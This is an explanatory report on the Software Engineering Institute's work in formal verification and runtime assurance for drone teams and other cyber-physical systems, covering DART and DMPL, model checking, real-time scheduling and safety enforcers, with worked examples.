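# Formal verification and runtime assurance for autonomous systems at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute

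## The institute, the problem and the basic concepts

The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) is a research center in Pittsburgh that Carnegie Mellon University runs for the US Department of Defense. Since about 2014 a group of its researchers has worked on how to prove that a machine such as a drone, driverless car or medical device stays safe when nobody can verify most of the software controlling it. Engineers use the term cyber-physical systems for machines like these, in which software senses and controls a physical process.

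The group began with formal verification, mathematical proof that a program or model satisfies a stated property in every case the model covers. The group tried to verify whole teams of vehicles before they flew. Later it moved to runtime assurance, in which a small trusted component checks the unverified software's commands while the machine is running and replaces any unsafe ones.

### The institute and the researchers

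The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) is a federally funded research and development center, which means that the government pays for it and an outside body operates it. The Department of Defense, which Carnegie Mellon now calls the Department of War, chose the university to host the institute in 1984, and work started early the next year. The department renewed the university's contract for another five years in June 2025. Carnegie Mellon's *Renewed Mission* describes the SEI as the only such center focused on software engineering, artificial intelligence and cybersecurity.

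The verification work belongs to the Assuring Cyber-Physical Systems directorate in the SEI's Software Solutions Division. It is separate from the SEI's AI Division, which was set up in 2021 according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Paul Nielsen to Conclude Over Two Decades of Guiding the SEI's Growth*. The Software Engineering Institute's *About Assuring Cyber-Physical Team* describes two lines of work in the directorate. One uses tools that analyze models of a system's architecture, so that engineers find design errors early. The other, which is the relevant one here, verifies code for its timing (an airbag must always inflate within 20 milliseconds), its logic (the computed value must be correct) and its fit with the physics (the control algorithm must keep the drone stable). The Software Engineering Institute's *SEI Overview* (2023) gives the aim as fast, automatic verification of systems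 that mix verified and unverified components, so that each output is correct, arrives on time and has the intended physical effect, such as preventing a crash.

Four researchers appear throughout this report. Sagar Chaki works on software model checking, the automatic verification of program code. Dionisio de Niz works on real-time scheduling and co-wrote a 2009 paper on mixed-criticality scheduling. This kind of scheduling lets tasks share a processor while preventing less critical tasks from making more critical ones miss their deadlines. Bjorn Andersson also works on scheduling, and on combining several safety components in one machine. Gabriel Moreno works on self-adaptation, in which software reconfigures itself as its surroundings change.

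Their current positions are only partly clear. *Mixed-Trust Real-Time Computation*, an undated talk abstract by de Niz, gives his title as technical director of the directorate. The Software Engineering Institute's *The SEI* lists an April 2024 SEI white paper by Andersson, de Niz and their colleague Mark Klein among the latest publications. Chaki has probably left, since Patent Leaderboard's *Sagar Chaki* lists an inventor of that name, in Pennsylvania, on a 2021 Siemens patent about checking whether two designs are equivalent.

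### Why testing and proof both fall short

Software had caused or contributed to disasters in physical machines well before drones used machine learning. In January 2015 Hissam, Kyle and colleagues, in *Engineering High Assurance Distributed Cyber Physical Systems*, cited the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, along with failures in the Gripen fighter, the V-22 Osprey and the Airbus A320. Each of those cases involved a single machine, whereas the SEI team wanted to assure groups of machines that cooperate and change their own behavior during a mission.

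Testing is much weaker when drones coordinate and adapt. The outcome depends on where each drone is, what it has heard from the others and the order in which messages arrive, so each added drone multiplies the number of possible situations. A drone that switches formation mid-flight is also, in effect, running a different program from the one it took off with. Sensors may degrade unexpectedly, a teammate may drop out or, in an example from Hissam and colleagues, a forest fire may appear on the planned route. In the talk *Engineering High Assurance Software for Distributed Adaptive Real Time Systems* (2015), the SEI team called high assurance for these systems "infeasible with current testing-based approaches".

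Proof is the obvious alternative because it covers all the cases at once, but exhaustive verification does not scale to real systems, as de Niz, Andersson and Moreno acknowledged in *Safety Enforcement for the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2018). They also identified an obstacle that more computing power would not remove. If a learning-enabled component, whose behavior comes from machine learning rather than explicitly written rules, keeps changing during operation, nobody can list all its behaviors before deployment, so they cannot all be verified in advance.

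This second argument is strongest for components that keep learning in the field. A neural network whose parameters no longer change is a fixed function, and researchers can prove some properties of small networks of this kind. But there is usually no written rule for what counts as a correct output (for example, in recognizing a pedestrian), and the network may be far too large for the available tools. So the practical conclusion mostly holds.

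De Niz and colleagues place a small component, which they call an enforcer, between the motors and the complicated software, which they leave unverified. If the enforcer is correct, always runs in time and the unverified software cannot corrupt it, the machine stays safe whatever the rest of the code does. Proving these three properties takes tools from logic and scheduling.

### Model checking and SMT solving

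Model checking is a way to prove a property by exploring every state a system can reach. For example, the property might be that two drones on a grid of 10 by 10 cells never occupy the same cell. The drones have 100 × 100 = 10,000 joint positions. The model checker starts from the initial position and computes every position that one step could lead to. It adds the new ones to its list and repeats the process from each. If it reaches a collision, it outputs the sequence of steps that led there, called a counterexample, which engineers use to find the bug. If it runs out of new positions without reaching a collision, the property holds for the model.

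A third drone brings the number of joint positions to a million, and five drones bring it to ten billion, before the model includes any speeds, battery levels or messages in transit. This growth is called state explosion, and it is the main reason that verification fails to scale. Real code is worse than a grid, since one 32-bit variable has over four billion possible values. Software model checkers reduce the problem by grouping values together (treating all positions inside the fence as one case, say) or by encoding huge sets of states as a single formula. These techniques help a great deal but do not eliminate the problem. The 2015 toolchain of Hissam and colleagues already generated code to monitor, during flight, some of the safety properties that the model checker could not handle.

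A proof of this kind also applies to the real system only if its model is accurate. If the model allows a drone to move only one cell per step but a gust of wind pushes it two, the drones may collide even though the theorem is true.

SMT solvers attack a related problem without listing states. SMT stands for satisfiability modulo theories, and a solver is a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all be true together. Suppose a drone moves along a line toward a fence at 100 meters, and one command can move it at most 5 meters either way. An engineer who wants to know whether every command is safe up to the 95-meter mark asks for a violation: is there a position $x$ and a movement $d$ such that

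$$x \le 95, \qquad -5 \le d \le 5, \qquad x + d > 100\,?$$

No values satisfy the constraints, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable," which amounts to a proof that covers infinitely many positions. Changing 95 to 96 makes the constraints satisfiable. The solver can then return $x = 96$, $d = 5$, which puts the drone at 101 meters, one meter past the fence.

A typical solver alternates between searching for a combination of true and false values that satisfies the logical structure and passing the resulting inequalities to an arithmetic procedure. If the inequalities contradict each other, the solver rules out that combination and tries another. Engineers can use a solver before deployment, to prove that a safety rule works, or during operation, to judge a command and find a substitute. De Niz and colleagues did the latter with Z3, a widely used SMT solver. Search time can vary greatly between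 inputs that look alike, which is a problem during flight because a drone cannot pause until the solver finishes.

### Deadlines and the Liu and Layland test

A correct command that arrives late can still crash a drone. To keep the drone level in wind, the flight software has to read the gyroscope and accelerometers, calculate a correction and adjust the propeller speeds many times a second. Engineers organize this work as a periodic task, a piece of code that runs once every fixed interval, called its period. The deadline for each run is the start of the next period. To analyze the timing, engineers also give each task a worst-case execution time, the most processor time they assume one run will need.

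Several tasks usually share one processor, and a scheduler decides which one runs. Under fixed-priority scheduling, the scheduler always runs the highest-priority task that is ready. If a higher-priority task becomes ready while another is running, the scheduler interrupts (preempts) the running task and resumes it later. The rate-monotonic rule gives higher priority to tasks with shorter periods.

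In 1973 C. L. Liu and James Layland gave a simple test for whether such a set of tasks always meets its deadlines. Divide each task's worst-case execution time $C_i$ by its period $T_i$ to get its utilization, the share of the processor it needs, and add up the shares. If

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{C_i}{T_i} \le \ln 2 \approx 0.69,$$

then no task ever misses a deadline. Here is an invented example with three tasks on a drone:

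| Task | Period | Worst-case execution time | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilization | 10 ms | 2 ms | 0.20 |
| Obstacle detection | 20 ms | 5 ms | 0.25 |
| Fence check | 50 ms | 10 ms | 0.20 |
| Total | | | 0.65 |

The total is below 0.69, so the set passes. Suppose all three tasks wake at time zero. Stabilization runs until 2 ms and obstacle detection until 7 ms. The fence check then runs for 3 ms, until stabilization wakes again at 10 ms and preempts it. The fence check resumes at 12 ms and finishes at 19 ms, before its deadline at 50 ms.

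The test is conservative. Its bound of 0.69 is the limit for a large number of tasks, and the exact bound for three tasks is about 0.78. Some task sets meet every deadline at a utilization of 1.0, particularly when each period is a multiple of the next shorter one. If a task set fails the test, an engineer therefore needs a more precise analysis to determine whether it will meet its deadlines.

The more serious weakness is in the inputs. Suppose obstacle detection is a learning-enabled component, and on a cluttered scene it takes 15 ms instead of the assumed 5. It still finishes at 19 ms, within its 20 ms deadline. But the fence check, which needs 10 ms of processor time, gets only 2 ms in its first 50 ms and misses its deadline. The fault in obstacle detection has disabled the safety check, which has no fault of its own. Rate-monotonic scheduling sets a task's priority by how often it runs,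 not by how important it is, and mixed-criticality scheduling is meant to address this.

### The Simplex architecture

The idea of guarding complicated software with something simpler is older than the SEI projects. In 1998 Danbing Seto, Bruce Krogh, Lui Sha and Alongkrit Chutinan described the Simplex architecture, which they designed to let engineers upgrade a running control system without risking a crash. De Niz and colleagues discuss it as related work, and it is the clearest precursor of runtime assurance.

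Simplex has two controllers and a monitor. The complex controller normally runs the system. It performs better than the simple one, but nobody has verified it. Whenever the system is in danger of becoming unstable, the monitor switches control to the simple controller, which engineers trust.

Both safety and performance depend on where the monitor switches to the trusted controller. For example, a drone flying toward a fence at 4 meters per second needs 4 meters to stop if its trusted controller can brake at 2 meters per second squared. If the monitor checks the drone only every quarter of a second, the drone may travel another meter before the monitor reacts, so the switching boundary must be at least 5 meters from the fence. A closer boundary is unsafe, and one much farther away unnecessarily gives up the complex controller's better performance. Seto and colleagues used control theory to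 place this boundary. In 2014, Stanley Bak and others combined such advance analysis with calculations, made during operation, of which states the system could reach. This allowed the complex controller to stay in charge safely for longer.

The SEI's enforcers keep the basic division of labor, in which the trusted part only has to be safe and the untrusted part supplies the performance. The change is that an enforcer checks each command and replaces the unsafe ones, so the complex software can stay in control between interventions. The SEI group also focused more on timing and on machines that need several enforcers at once.

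### Chronology of the work

- 2014 to 2016: the Distributed Adaptive Real-Time (DART) project tried to verify teams of adaptive vehicles before deployment. Chaki presented it to a US Army research center in January 2015, in slides with a 2014 copyright (Chaki (2015), in *Verifying DART Systems (DART)*), and the project was still under way for a workshop talk the next year, ACM SIGAda's *Modeling, Verifying, and Generating Software for Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016).
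- 2017: the focus moved to enforcers that act during operation, a project that de Niz (2017), in *Certifiable Distributed Runtime Assurance*, presented at the institute's annual research review. Five of the seven authors of the 2015 DART paper worked on it. They had already begun adapting a hypervisor, a small layer of software beneath the operating system, to protect the enforcers from tampering.
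- 2019: de Niz, Andersson, Klein, Moreno and three others published the resulting design, mixed-trust computing, which the Software Engineering Institute describes as the first framework to allow untrusted components in critical functions while preserving guarantees of logic and timing, even against attackers. One co-author, John Lehoczky, had written an SEI report on real-time scheduling with Sha thirty years earlier.
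- 2020 to 2021: Rapid Certifiable Trust aimed to get military systems into use sooner. The plan, according to de Niz (2020), in *Rapid Certification of Trust*, was to let developers use unverified off-the-shelf software, such as open-source drone autopilots, with verified enforcers around it.
- Later work: the group took up systems that change. De Niz's undated talk extends mixed-trust computing to machines that drop into a degraded mode, where safety has to hold during the transition as well as before and after it. Another project, Symbolic Assurance Refinement, uses formal methods to automate the argument that a system deserves certification, a process that the Software Engineering Institute calls "manual, slow, and error prone" as engineers now practice it.

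## Verifying a team of drones before it flies: the DART project

The Distributed Adaptive Real-Time (DART) project tried to answer as many safety questions as possible before takeoff. Its researchers built tools that take a description of a drone team and its requirements, check it, and then generate the flight code from it. They developed these tools around one practice mission, which they called the model problem.

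### The model problem

A leader drone carries the sensors the mission depends on, and other drones fly around it to protect it from attack. In the version Chaki presented in January 2015, ten protectors surround one leader on a flat grid. When the leader moves forward, the front guard has to make room, the rear guard has to close the gap, and two spare drones fly around to the front at the same time. Any of these moves could cause a collision.

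The researchers divided the requirements into two kinds. Guaranteed requirements, such as avoiding collisions, must hold in every case, while best-effort requirements, such as protecting the leader, only have to hold with high enough probability. The researchers therefore use the tools to try to prove that the drones never collide, but only to estimate how well the drones protect the leader.

*DMPL* (Chaki and Kyle, 2016) gives the fullest account of a smaller version with one leader and four protectors. The leader must reach a set location before time runs out, and one quarter of the map is much more dangerous than the rest. A tight formation protects the leader better than a loose one but moves at about half the speed. Software on the leader chooses between the formations based on the hazards ahead and the time left.

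### From specification to C++ code

Engineers write the drones' behavior and the requirements in DMPL, the DART Modeling and Programming Language, whose syntax resembles C++. A DMPL program defines roles, here leader and protector. Each role consists of threads, which are periodic tasks.

The tools then run three checks. A scheduling analysis determines whether the critical threads always meet their deadlines. A software model checker searches for violations of the guaranteed requirements, and repeated simulation estimates how often the best-effort requirements hold. If a check fails, the tools trace the failure to the responsible part of the specification. Once the program passes, a compiler translates it into C++.

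The generated code relies on a special scheduler and on MADARA, a software layer that copies shared variables between drones over the network. Messages can arrive late or out of order, so MADARA attaches a counter to each variable and discards any value older than the one it already has. The team later connected DMPL to AADL, a standard language for describing a system's architecture. *CPS Research* (de Niz and Chaki, 2017) describes a workflow in which engineers specify the threads and their timing in AADL, and a tool generates the matching DMPL annotations.

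A "require" statement expresses a guaranteed requirement. Here is the one from the five-drone program, with shortened names for the drones:

```
pure bool NoCollisions() {
  forall_distinct_node_pair (a, b) {
    if (x@a == x@b && y@a == y@b) return false;
  }
  return true;
}

require COLLISION_AVOIDANCE => NoCollisions;
```

The expression `x@a` means the x coordinate of drone `a`. The function checks every pair of drones and returns false if any two occupy the same cell. The last line requires the function to return true at the start of every round of the collision-avoidance thread. The compiler rejects the program if a function marked `pure` changes a shared variable.

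An "expect" statement expresses a best-effort requirement, such as keeping the leader protected. In Hissam and colleagues' design, the program passes if the probability that the leader stays protected over a given mission time exceeds a specified threshold.

### Model checking the collision-avoidance protocol

The collision-avoidance thread uses a lock for each grid cell. A drone works out its next cell, requests it and then moves. Five drones run this code at once, so a direct check would have to cover every order in which their steps and messages could interleave. Even if each drone took just one uninterrupted step per round, each round would have 120 possible orders.

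DMPL avoids this problem by restricting how drones communicate. Each run of a thread copies the shared variables at the start, works on the copies and writes all its results back at the end. The collision-avoidance thread is also synchronous, which means that every drone runs it once per round and the others see what that drone wrote only in the next round. The order in which the drones run within a round therefore makes no difference.

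This lets the compiler turn the whole team's program into one ordinary C program, a step called sequentialization. The C program keeps two copies of the drones' shared variables, one for the start of a round and one for the end. It runs each drone's thread in turn, reading from the first copy and writing to the second, then repeats this with the copies swapped. Between these passes, it gives an arbitrary value to every variable that some other thread could change. A proof about this program therefore holds whatever the path planner or the adaptation software decides, as long as they affect the protocol only through those variables. The SEI's later enforcers use the same idea of proving safety without trusting the complicated software.

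Chaki and Kyle checked the C program with CBMC, an existing model checker, in two ways. First, they looked for bugs by having CBMC explore five passes through the main loop. This took a few seconds on a laptop and exposed several programming errors, such as mistyped variable names and missing checks. However, this method cannot show that the drones are safe after the fifth pass.

They used induction for a full proof. CBMC starts from any state that satisfies the property, runs the loop body once and checks that the property still holds. If it does, drones that start in separate cells will always stay in separate cells.

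The property "no two drones share a cell" is too weak to prove in this way. In some states that satisfy it, two drones are already moving into the same empty cell, and the next step is a collision. The real protocol may never reach such a state, but the proof must still cover it unless engineers add further facts, called invariants, that exclude it (for example, that a moving drone always holds the lock on its destination). Chaki and Kyle needed ten extra invariants, which took one person a day to find. CBMC then completed the proof in a few seconds.

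The verification took little computation, and most of the effort was human work. The five-drone program had about 1,300 lines of DMPL, plus about 1,000 lines of C++ adaptation software that the proof did not cover.

The proof also depends on several assumptions:

- **The rounds stay synchronized.** The generated code enforces this by making each drone wait for the others at the start and end of a round. If the others are not ready, the thread gives up and tries again in its next period. One consequence is that a drone that falls silent can stop the protocol for the whole team.
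- **The number of drones is fixed.** CBMC checks a program for a particular team, so a proof for five drones does not cover six. Chaki and Kyle also verified collision avoidance in four other examples, with teams of three to nine robots. Two of these initially had bugs, because the researchers had copied code from examples they had already verified and overlooked differences in the other threads.
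- **The grid matches the physical world.** The property compares coordinates stored in software. Chaki's 2015 version explicitly assumed perfect communication and perfect knowledge of position. With a large enough position error, two real drones could touch while their software placed them in different cells.

The team tested the generated code with quadcopter models in V-REP, a robot simulator, and it behaved as expected. The result is useful evidence that the compiler works, but much weaker evidence that the drones would handle wind, radio loss or faulty sensors.

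### ZSRM: protecting critical threads from overload

A correct collision-avoidance thread is of little use if another thread keeps it from running. In the earlier scheduling example, the fence check missed its deadline because obstacle detection overran.

To prevent this, DART used zero-slack rate-monotonic (ZSRM) scheduling, the method from de Niz's 2009 paper. Each thread has a priority based on its period and, separately, a criticality based on its importance. Before the flight, an analysis computes each thread's zero-slack instant, the latest time a run of that thread can start or resume and still meet its deadline. Until that instant, the scheduler follows the priorities. If the run hasn't finished by then, the scheduler suspends less critical threads so the run can finish.

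In the fence example, suppose the fence check is more critical than obstacle detection and as critical as stabilization. It needs 10 ms of processor time before its deadline at 50 ms, and stabilization will occupy the processor from 40 to 42 ms. Its zero-slack instant is therefore 38 ms. By then, the fence check has run for only 1 ms because obstacle detection is overloaded. The scheduler then suspends obstacle detection, and the fence check runs from 38 to 40 ms and from 42 to 49 ms, finishing 1 ms before its deadline. By design, obstacle detection misses its deadline at 40 ms.

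ZSRM also fits well with the logical proof. A thread writes its results only at the end of a run. This means that if the scheduler delays a run past its deadline, the generated code discards the results and leaves the shared variables unchanged, so the proof can treat the run as if it had never happened.

The program for the five-drone mission gives these figures for the leader:

| Thread | Period | Normal execution time | Overload execution time | Criticality |
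|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 100 ms | 15 ms | 30 ms | 4 |
| Path planning | 100 ms | 10 ms | 20 ms | 3 |
| Adaptation | 4 s | 10 ms | 20 ms | 2 |

Even if all three threads reach their overload times, they need only about 51% of the processor, so ordinary rate-monotonic scheduling would also meet every deadline. The example shows how engineers specify timing in DMPL but is not a demanding test of ZSRM. The guarantee also depends on accurate execution times, and Chaki and Kyle left estimating them to a separate procedure.

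### Statistical model checking

Whether the protectors keep the leader safe depends partly on chance, so the team estimated a probability. Statistical model checking simulates $n$ missions under randomly drawn conditions, counts how many include the event of interest (such as the leader losing its protection) and divides by $n$. If the true probability is $p$, the estimate has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Dividing this by $p$ gives the relative error:

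$$\text{RE} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{pn}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n = \frac{1-p}{p\,\text{RE}^2}.$$

Suppose that the leader loses its protection in 1% of missions, and that engineers want a relative error of 10%, meaning that the estimate is typically off by about 0.1 percentage points. They need

$$n = \frac{0.99}{0.01 \times 0.1^2} = 9{,}900$$

simulated missions. At one minute each, these would take almost seven days on one computer. An event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would need about a million missions.

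One response is to run the simulations on more computers. In *Statistical Model Checking of Distributed Adaptive Real-Time Software*, Kyle, Hansen and Chaki (2015) present a distributed tool that runs DMPL programs in virtual machines, which keep the simulations from interfering with one another. They tried it on a team of robots.

The group also looked for ways to reduce the number of simulations needed. Importance sampling is a standard technique that makes the rare event more common in the simulations and then corrects the result mathematically. It usually shifts the distribution of the random inputs toward the values that cause the event. This works poorly when those values lie in several separate regions, as they often do in software, where different inputs take different paths through the code.

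In *Semantic Importance Sampling for Statistical Model Checking*, Hansen, Wrage and colleagues used an SMT solver to locate the dangerous inputs before running simulations. The solver determines whether the event is possible anywhere in the full range of inputs. If it is, the algorithm splits the range into two equally probable halves and checks each the same way. It discards every piece where the event is impossible and keeps splitting the others up to a set depth. The simulations then draw inputs only from the remaining pieces. To correct for this, the algorithm multiplies the event's observed frequency by the total probability of those pieces.

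In one example, an input is spread evenly between 0 and 10, and a failure occurs only from 2.99 to 3.01 and from 6.99 to 7.01. The failure probability is 0.004, so ordinary simulation needs 24,900 runs for a relative error of 10%. Ten rounds of splitting divide the range into 1,024 pieces, and the solver can rule out all but six. About 68% of the inputs in those six pieces cause a failure, so 47 runs are enough.

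Hansen and colleagues tested the method on four small problems, including an air hockey puck and a bouncing ball. It reduced the number of simulations by a factor of about 5 to more than 600. In the longest-running case, total computing time fell from almost four hours to about five minutes. But running the solver also takes time, and the air hockey problem at 1% relative error took at least 228 seconds with the method, compared with 7 seconds without it.

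None of the four problems was the drone mission. The method requires writing the whole system as a formula that the solver can handle, which is much harder for a drone team in a physics simulator than for a bouncing ball. So these results do not show that the method would reduce the computation needed for DART's own simulations.

### Proactive self-adaptation and DARTSim

The drones also have to change their behavior during the mission, and some changes take time. A team that starts climbing only when it reaches a threat may gain height too late. Proactive self-adaptation accounts for this delay, called latency, by predicting what the team will need and starting the change early.

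In 2019, Moreno, Kinneer and colleagues released *DARTSim*, a simulator for comparing ways of making these decisions. A simulated drone team flies a fixed route, divided into segments, over ground with hidden targets and threats. Flying low makes it easier to detect targets but also easier for a threat to destroy the team. The mission succeeds if the team survives and detects at least half of the targets.

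When the team flies over a threat at altitude $a$, the probability that the threat destroys it is

$$d = \frac{\max(0,\, r_T - a)}{r_T}\left((1-\varphi) + \frac{\varphi}{\psi}\right)\left((1-E) + \frac{E}{4}\right).$$

Here $r_T$ is the threat's range, $\varphi$ is 1 in tight formation and 0 in loose formation, and $\psi$ is the factor by which tight formation reduces the danger. $E$ is 1 when the team is jamming the threat electronically, which cuts the danger to a quarter. The formula for detecting a target has the same form, with the sensor's range in place of $r_T$ and a separate factor for the formation, so every protective measure also makes the team worse at finding targets.

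Suppose that threats reach 4 altitude levels and the sensor reaches 8. In loose formation without jamming, the probabilities are:

| Altitude level | Destroyed by a threat below | Detects a target below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 88% |
| 2 | 50% | 75% |
| 3 | 25% | 63% |
| 4 | 0% | 50% |

Staying at level 4 avoids all danger, but each target then has only an even chance of detection, so the mission could easily fail. It is better to descend where there are targets and climb where there are threats. Changes of formation and jamming take effect at once, but a change of altitude takes one full segment by default, so the adaptation software has to decide on a climb at least one segment ahead. It has to do this with uncertain information, because the forward-looking sensors sometimes miss threats or report ones that do not exist.

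Moreno and colleagues cite earlier studies in which accounting for latency made adaptation more effective. Their paper describes the simulator and does not compare the results of different approaches. DARTSim treats the team as a single unit and leaves out flight physics, so it can test high-level decisions but not whether the drones collide with one another.

### What happened when model checking did not scale

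The model checker could not always determine whether a guaranteed requirement held. Hissam and colleagues planned for this in 2015 by having the tool add a runtime monitor to the generated code when a requirement was too large to check and concerned a single drone. The monitor tested the requirement during flight. The tool added no monitor for requirements that the model checker had proved.

A monitor for a property that involves several drones would need current data from all of them, and the project team thought sharing that data during flight might be impractical. For these properties, the tool issued a warning instead of generating a monitor, and a person had to change the requirements or the design.

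This is a serious gap because collision avoidance, the most important requirement in the model problem, involves several drones. It had no automatic fallback if the proof failed. Even if the proof succeeded, the generated code did not check for a collision course when a gust of wind or a position error broke the proof's assumptions.

Chaki's roadmap from January 2015 included full verification of asynchronous threads, which do not wait for shared rounds, but Chaki and Kyle still listed it as future work in June 2016, along with handling faults and intrusions and finding the invariants automatically. They had also not verified that the drones eventually make progress. The collision requirement does not ensure this, because a team that never moves satisfies it.

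The verified code also shared a process with ordinary C++ libraries. Those libraries could run arbitrary code, so a bug in the path planner could in principle overwrite the variables that the collision proof relied on. The group's later hypervisor work addresses this kind of interference.

By 2017, de Niz and Chaki were presenting DART alongside a second project built on enforcers. They described enforcers and DMPL's restricted communication as two ways of limiting a system's behavior so that verification can scale. DART's monitors only checked whether a property held during flight, whereas an enforcer also replaces unsafe commands.

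## Replacing unsafe commands during operation: logical and temporal enforcers

The SEI group puts two kinds of enforcer between the unverified controller and the motors. A logical enforcer passes a command if it is safe and otherwise replaces it with a safe one. A temporal enforcer issues a default safe command if no checked command has arrived by a set time.

### Enforceable states and the enforcer's rule

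De Niz and colleagues describe the machine by a set of possible states, $S$. A drone's state might consist of its position and direction of flight. Engineers choose a subset $\varphi$ of safe states, such as all states in which the drone is inside a fence.

The enforcer runs once every period $P$. Each time, the machine is in some state $s$ and the controller proposes an action $\alpha$. $R_P(\alpha, s)$ is the set of states the machine could be in one period later. It can contain more than one state because, for example, wind can carry a drone to different places after the same command.

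A command that leads to a safe state can still be a bad one. A drone half a meter inside the fence and flying outward at 5 meters per second is in a safe state, but no command can stop it in time. The enforcer therefore works with a smaller set, the enforceable states $C_\varphi$. This is the largest subset of $\varphi$ in which every state has at least one action that keeps the machine in the subset:

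$$\forall s \in C_\varphi \;\; \exists \alpha : \; R_P(\alpha, s) \subseteq C_\varphi.$$

One way to find this set is to start with all the safe states and remove any state from which every action might lead outside the set. Each removal can leave other states without an action that is sure to stay inside, so the procedure repeats until there is nothing left to remove. It may never finish if positions and speeds are continuous. Engineers can then use a smaller set that they can prove has the same property, but the enforcer will intervene more often.

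For each enforceable state, engineers give the enforcer a nonempty set of permitted actions, $\mu(s)$, all of which lead only to enforceable states. The enforcer then outputs

$$\tilde{\alpha} = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if } \alpha \in \mu(s), \\ \text{pick}(\mu(s)) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where "pick" selects any member of the set.

Safety follows by induction. Suppose the machine starts in an enforceable state. Whatever the controller proposes, the command that reaches the motors belongs to $\mu(s)$, so the machine is in an enforceable state again one period later, and likewise after every later period. Since all enforceable states are safe, the machine is safe at every check. This holds for any controller, including a neural network or even malicious code.

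The enforceable states, like the ten extra invariants in the DART collision proof, exclude situations that are safe now but may lead to a collision in the next step.

### A geofence example

In the group's standard example, a drone flies at constant speed inside a rectangular fence, and an action is a direction of flight. *Formal Methods of Assurance for CPS* (De Niz, 2019) defines two distances that determine when the enforcer must act: $\delta_P$ is the farthest the drone can travel in one period, and $\delta_B$ is the farthest it can keep moving toward the fence after the enforcer orders it back.

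Suppose the drone flies at 5 meters per second, the enforcer checks it every 0.1 seconds, and the drone needs 2 meters to stop. Then $\delta_P$ is 0.5 meters and $\delta_B$ is 2 meters. The margin is their sum, as with the Simplex switching boundary, so the enforcer acts whenever the drone is within 2.5 meters of the fence.

If the fence is at 100 meters and the drone is at 97.4, the enforcer passes a command to keep going. At the next check, the drone is at 97.9 meters. The enforcer replaces the command with one that points back inside, and the drone stops at 99.9 meters. If the enforcer acted only within 2 meters of the fence, it would also pass the command at 97.9 meters. The drone would be at 98.4 meters by the next check, and even if the enforcer replaced the command then, the drone would stop at 100.4 meters, outside the fence.

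De Niz and colleagues simplify this example by counting a position as enforceable only if it is at least $\delta_B$ from every side. The induction therefore does not strictly apply to a braking drone, which passes through the excluded last 2 meters. Adding velocity to the state solves the problem, because a drone half a meter from the fence that has almost stopped is still enforceable.

### Combining enforcers that conflict

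A machine often needs several enforcers. For example, two drones may each have to stay inside a fence and keep a minimum distance from each other. If some commands satisfy both enforcers, the combined enforcer permits those commands, $\mu_1 \cap \mu_2$. Combining the enforcers is harder when no command satisfies both.

In 2017 Andersson, Chaki and de Niz developed two ways to handle such conflicts. The first ranks the enforcers before the flight. If no command satisfies all of them, the algorithm drops the lowest-ranked enforcer and tries again with the rest. It also drops a lower-ranked enforcer if the drone is already outside that enforcer's enforceable states.

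The second way adds a utility, a score for how well each command serves each enforcer. De Niz (2017), in *SEI CPS Projects*, scores a direction of flight as 75 minus its angle, in degrees, from the ideal direction. Suppose that straight back from the fence is 180° on the compass, that straight away from the other drone is 20°, and that each enforcer permits directions within 75° of its ideal. No direction satisfies both. If the fence ranks first, the priority rule may pick any direction from 105° to 255°. One possible choice is 240°, which takes the drone partly toward the other one. The scores help here:

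| Direction | Fence score | Separation score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150° | 45 | −55 | −10 |
| 240° | 15 | −65 | −50 |

The utility rule prefers 150°, which still obeys the fence enforcer but gives up less separation.

To run these rules in flight, the team wrote the enforcers as formulas for the SMT solver Z3, as described in *Limiting Run-time Behavior to Improve the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Andersson, de Niz and Moreno, 2019). To check a command, the solver tests whether the current state, the command and the enforcers' formulas can all be true together. To find a replacement, the enforcer leaves the command blank and the solver looks for one that satisfies the formulas. If there is no solution, the enforcers conflict. The enforcers' formulas stay loaded between checks, and the software adds and removes only the current state and command. This made the combination of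 enforcers about ten times faster, and no enforcer missed a deadline in the team's experiments.

The team tested the priority rule with two Parrot minidrones, which people flew with Xbox controllers while eight cameras tracked them. When one drone approached the other, the separation enforcer pushed the second one away until it reached the fence. If the fence had priority, the pushed drone stopped there and the two came too close, but if separation had priority, the pushed drone flew out through the fence.

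Prioritization therefore lets engineers choose which requirement fails, but only the top-ranked enforcer's guarantee holds in every conflict. A stronger design would compute the enforceable states for both requirements together, which would exclude positions where a drone can become trapped. That requires a larger model that also covers everything the other drone might do.

### Processor budgets and the temporal enforcer

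The induction also assumes that a checked command arrives every period. Unverified software can break this assumption by running too long. It may keep other tasks from using the processor, which de Niz and colleagues call unbounded preemption, or fail to finish its own work on time, which they call unbounded execution.

A processor budget solves the first problem. The operating system measures how long a task has used the processor and pauses the task when its budget runs out, so an overrun cannot take time from other tasks. The task gets a new budget at the start of its next period.

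But pausing a task does not make it finish any sooner. In the earlier example, obstacle detection has a period of 20 ms and an assumed execution time of 5 ms. Suppose it also issues steering commands and one run needs 15 ms. With a budget of 5 ms per period, the fence check now meets its deadline, but obstacle detection needs three periods to finish its run. It issues its command at 47 ms, based on a sensor reading from 45 ms earlier.

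The temporal enforcer deals with this by issuing a simple default command, such as hovering, when the normal budget runs out. Engineers reserve extra time for it, so that the task's total budget is

$$B_i = C_i + E_i,$$

where $C_i$ is the task's stated worst-case execution time and $E_i$ is that of the temporal enforcer. If the temporal enforcer needs 0.5 ms, the utilization of obstacle detection rises from 0.25 to 0.275. The total for the three tasks is then 0.675, which still passes the Liu and Layland test.

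The late command is based on old data, so engineers have to decide for each application whether to use it or discard it. The default command must also be safe in every state where a timeout could occur. Hovering, for example, is safe only if the drone still has room to stop.

Timing also affects the size of the safety margin. In the geofence example, the replacement command takes effect as soon as the enforcer runs. If the command could be delayed until the end of the period, the drone would travel another 0.5 meters, and the enforcer would have to act within 3 meters of the fence. De Niz also proposed analyzing how many periods in a row a machine can safely go without a command, since a drone far from the fence can miss several without danger.

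The temporal enforcer builds on a budget enforcer whose code Chaki and de Niz formally verified in 2017. The team extended that code to call the default action and account for the extra execution time. The proof of the original code does not automatically cover these additions. The temporal enforcer also relied on an unverified operating system kernel and scheduler, as de Niz acknowledged in 2019.

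### The minidrone test

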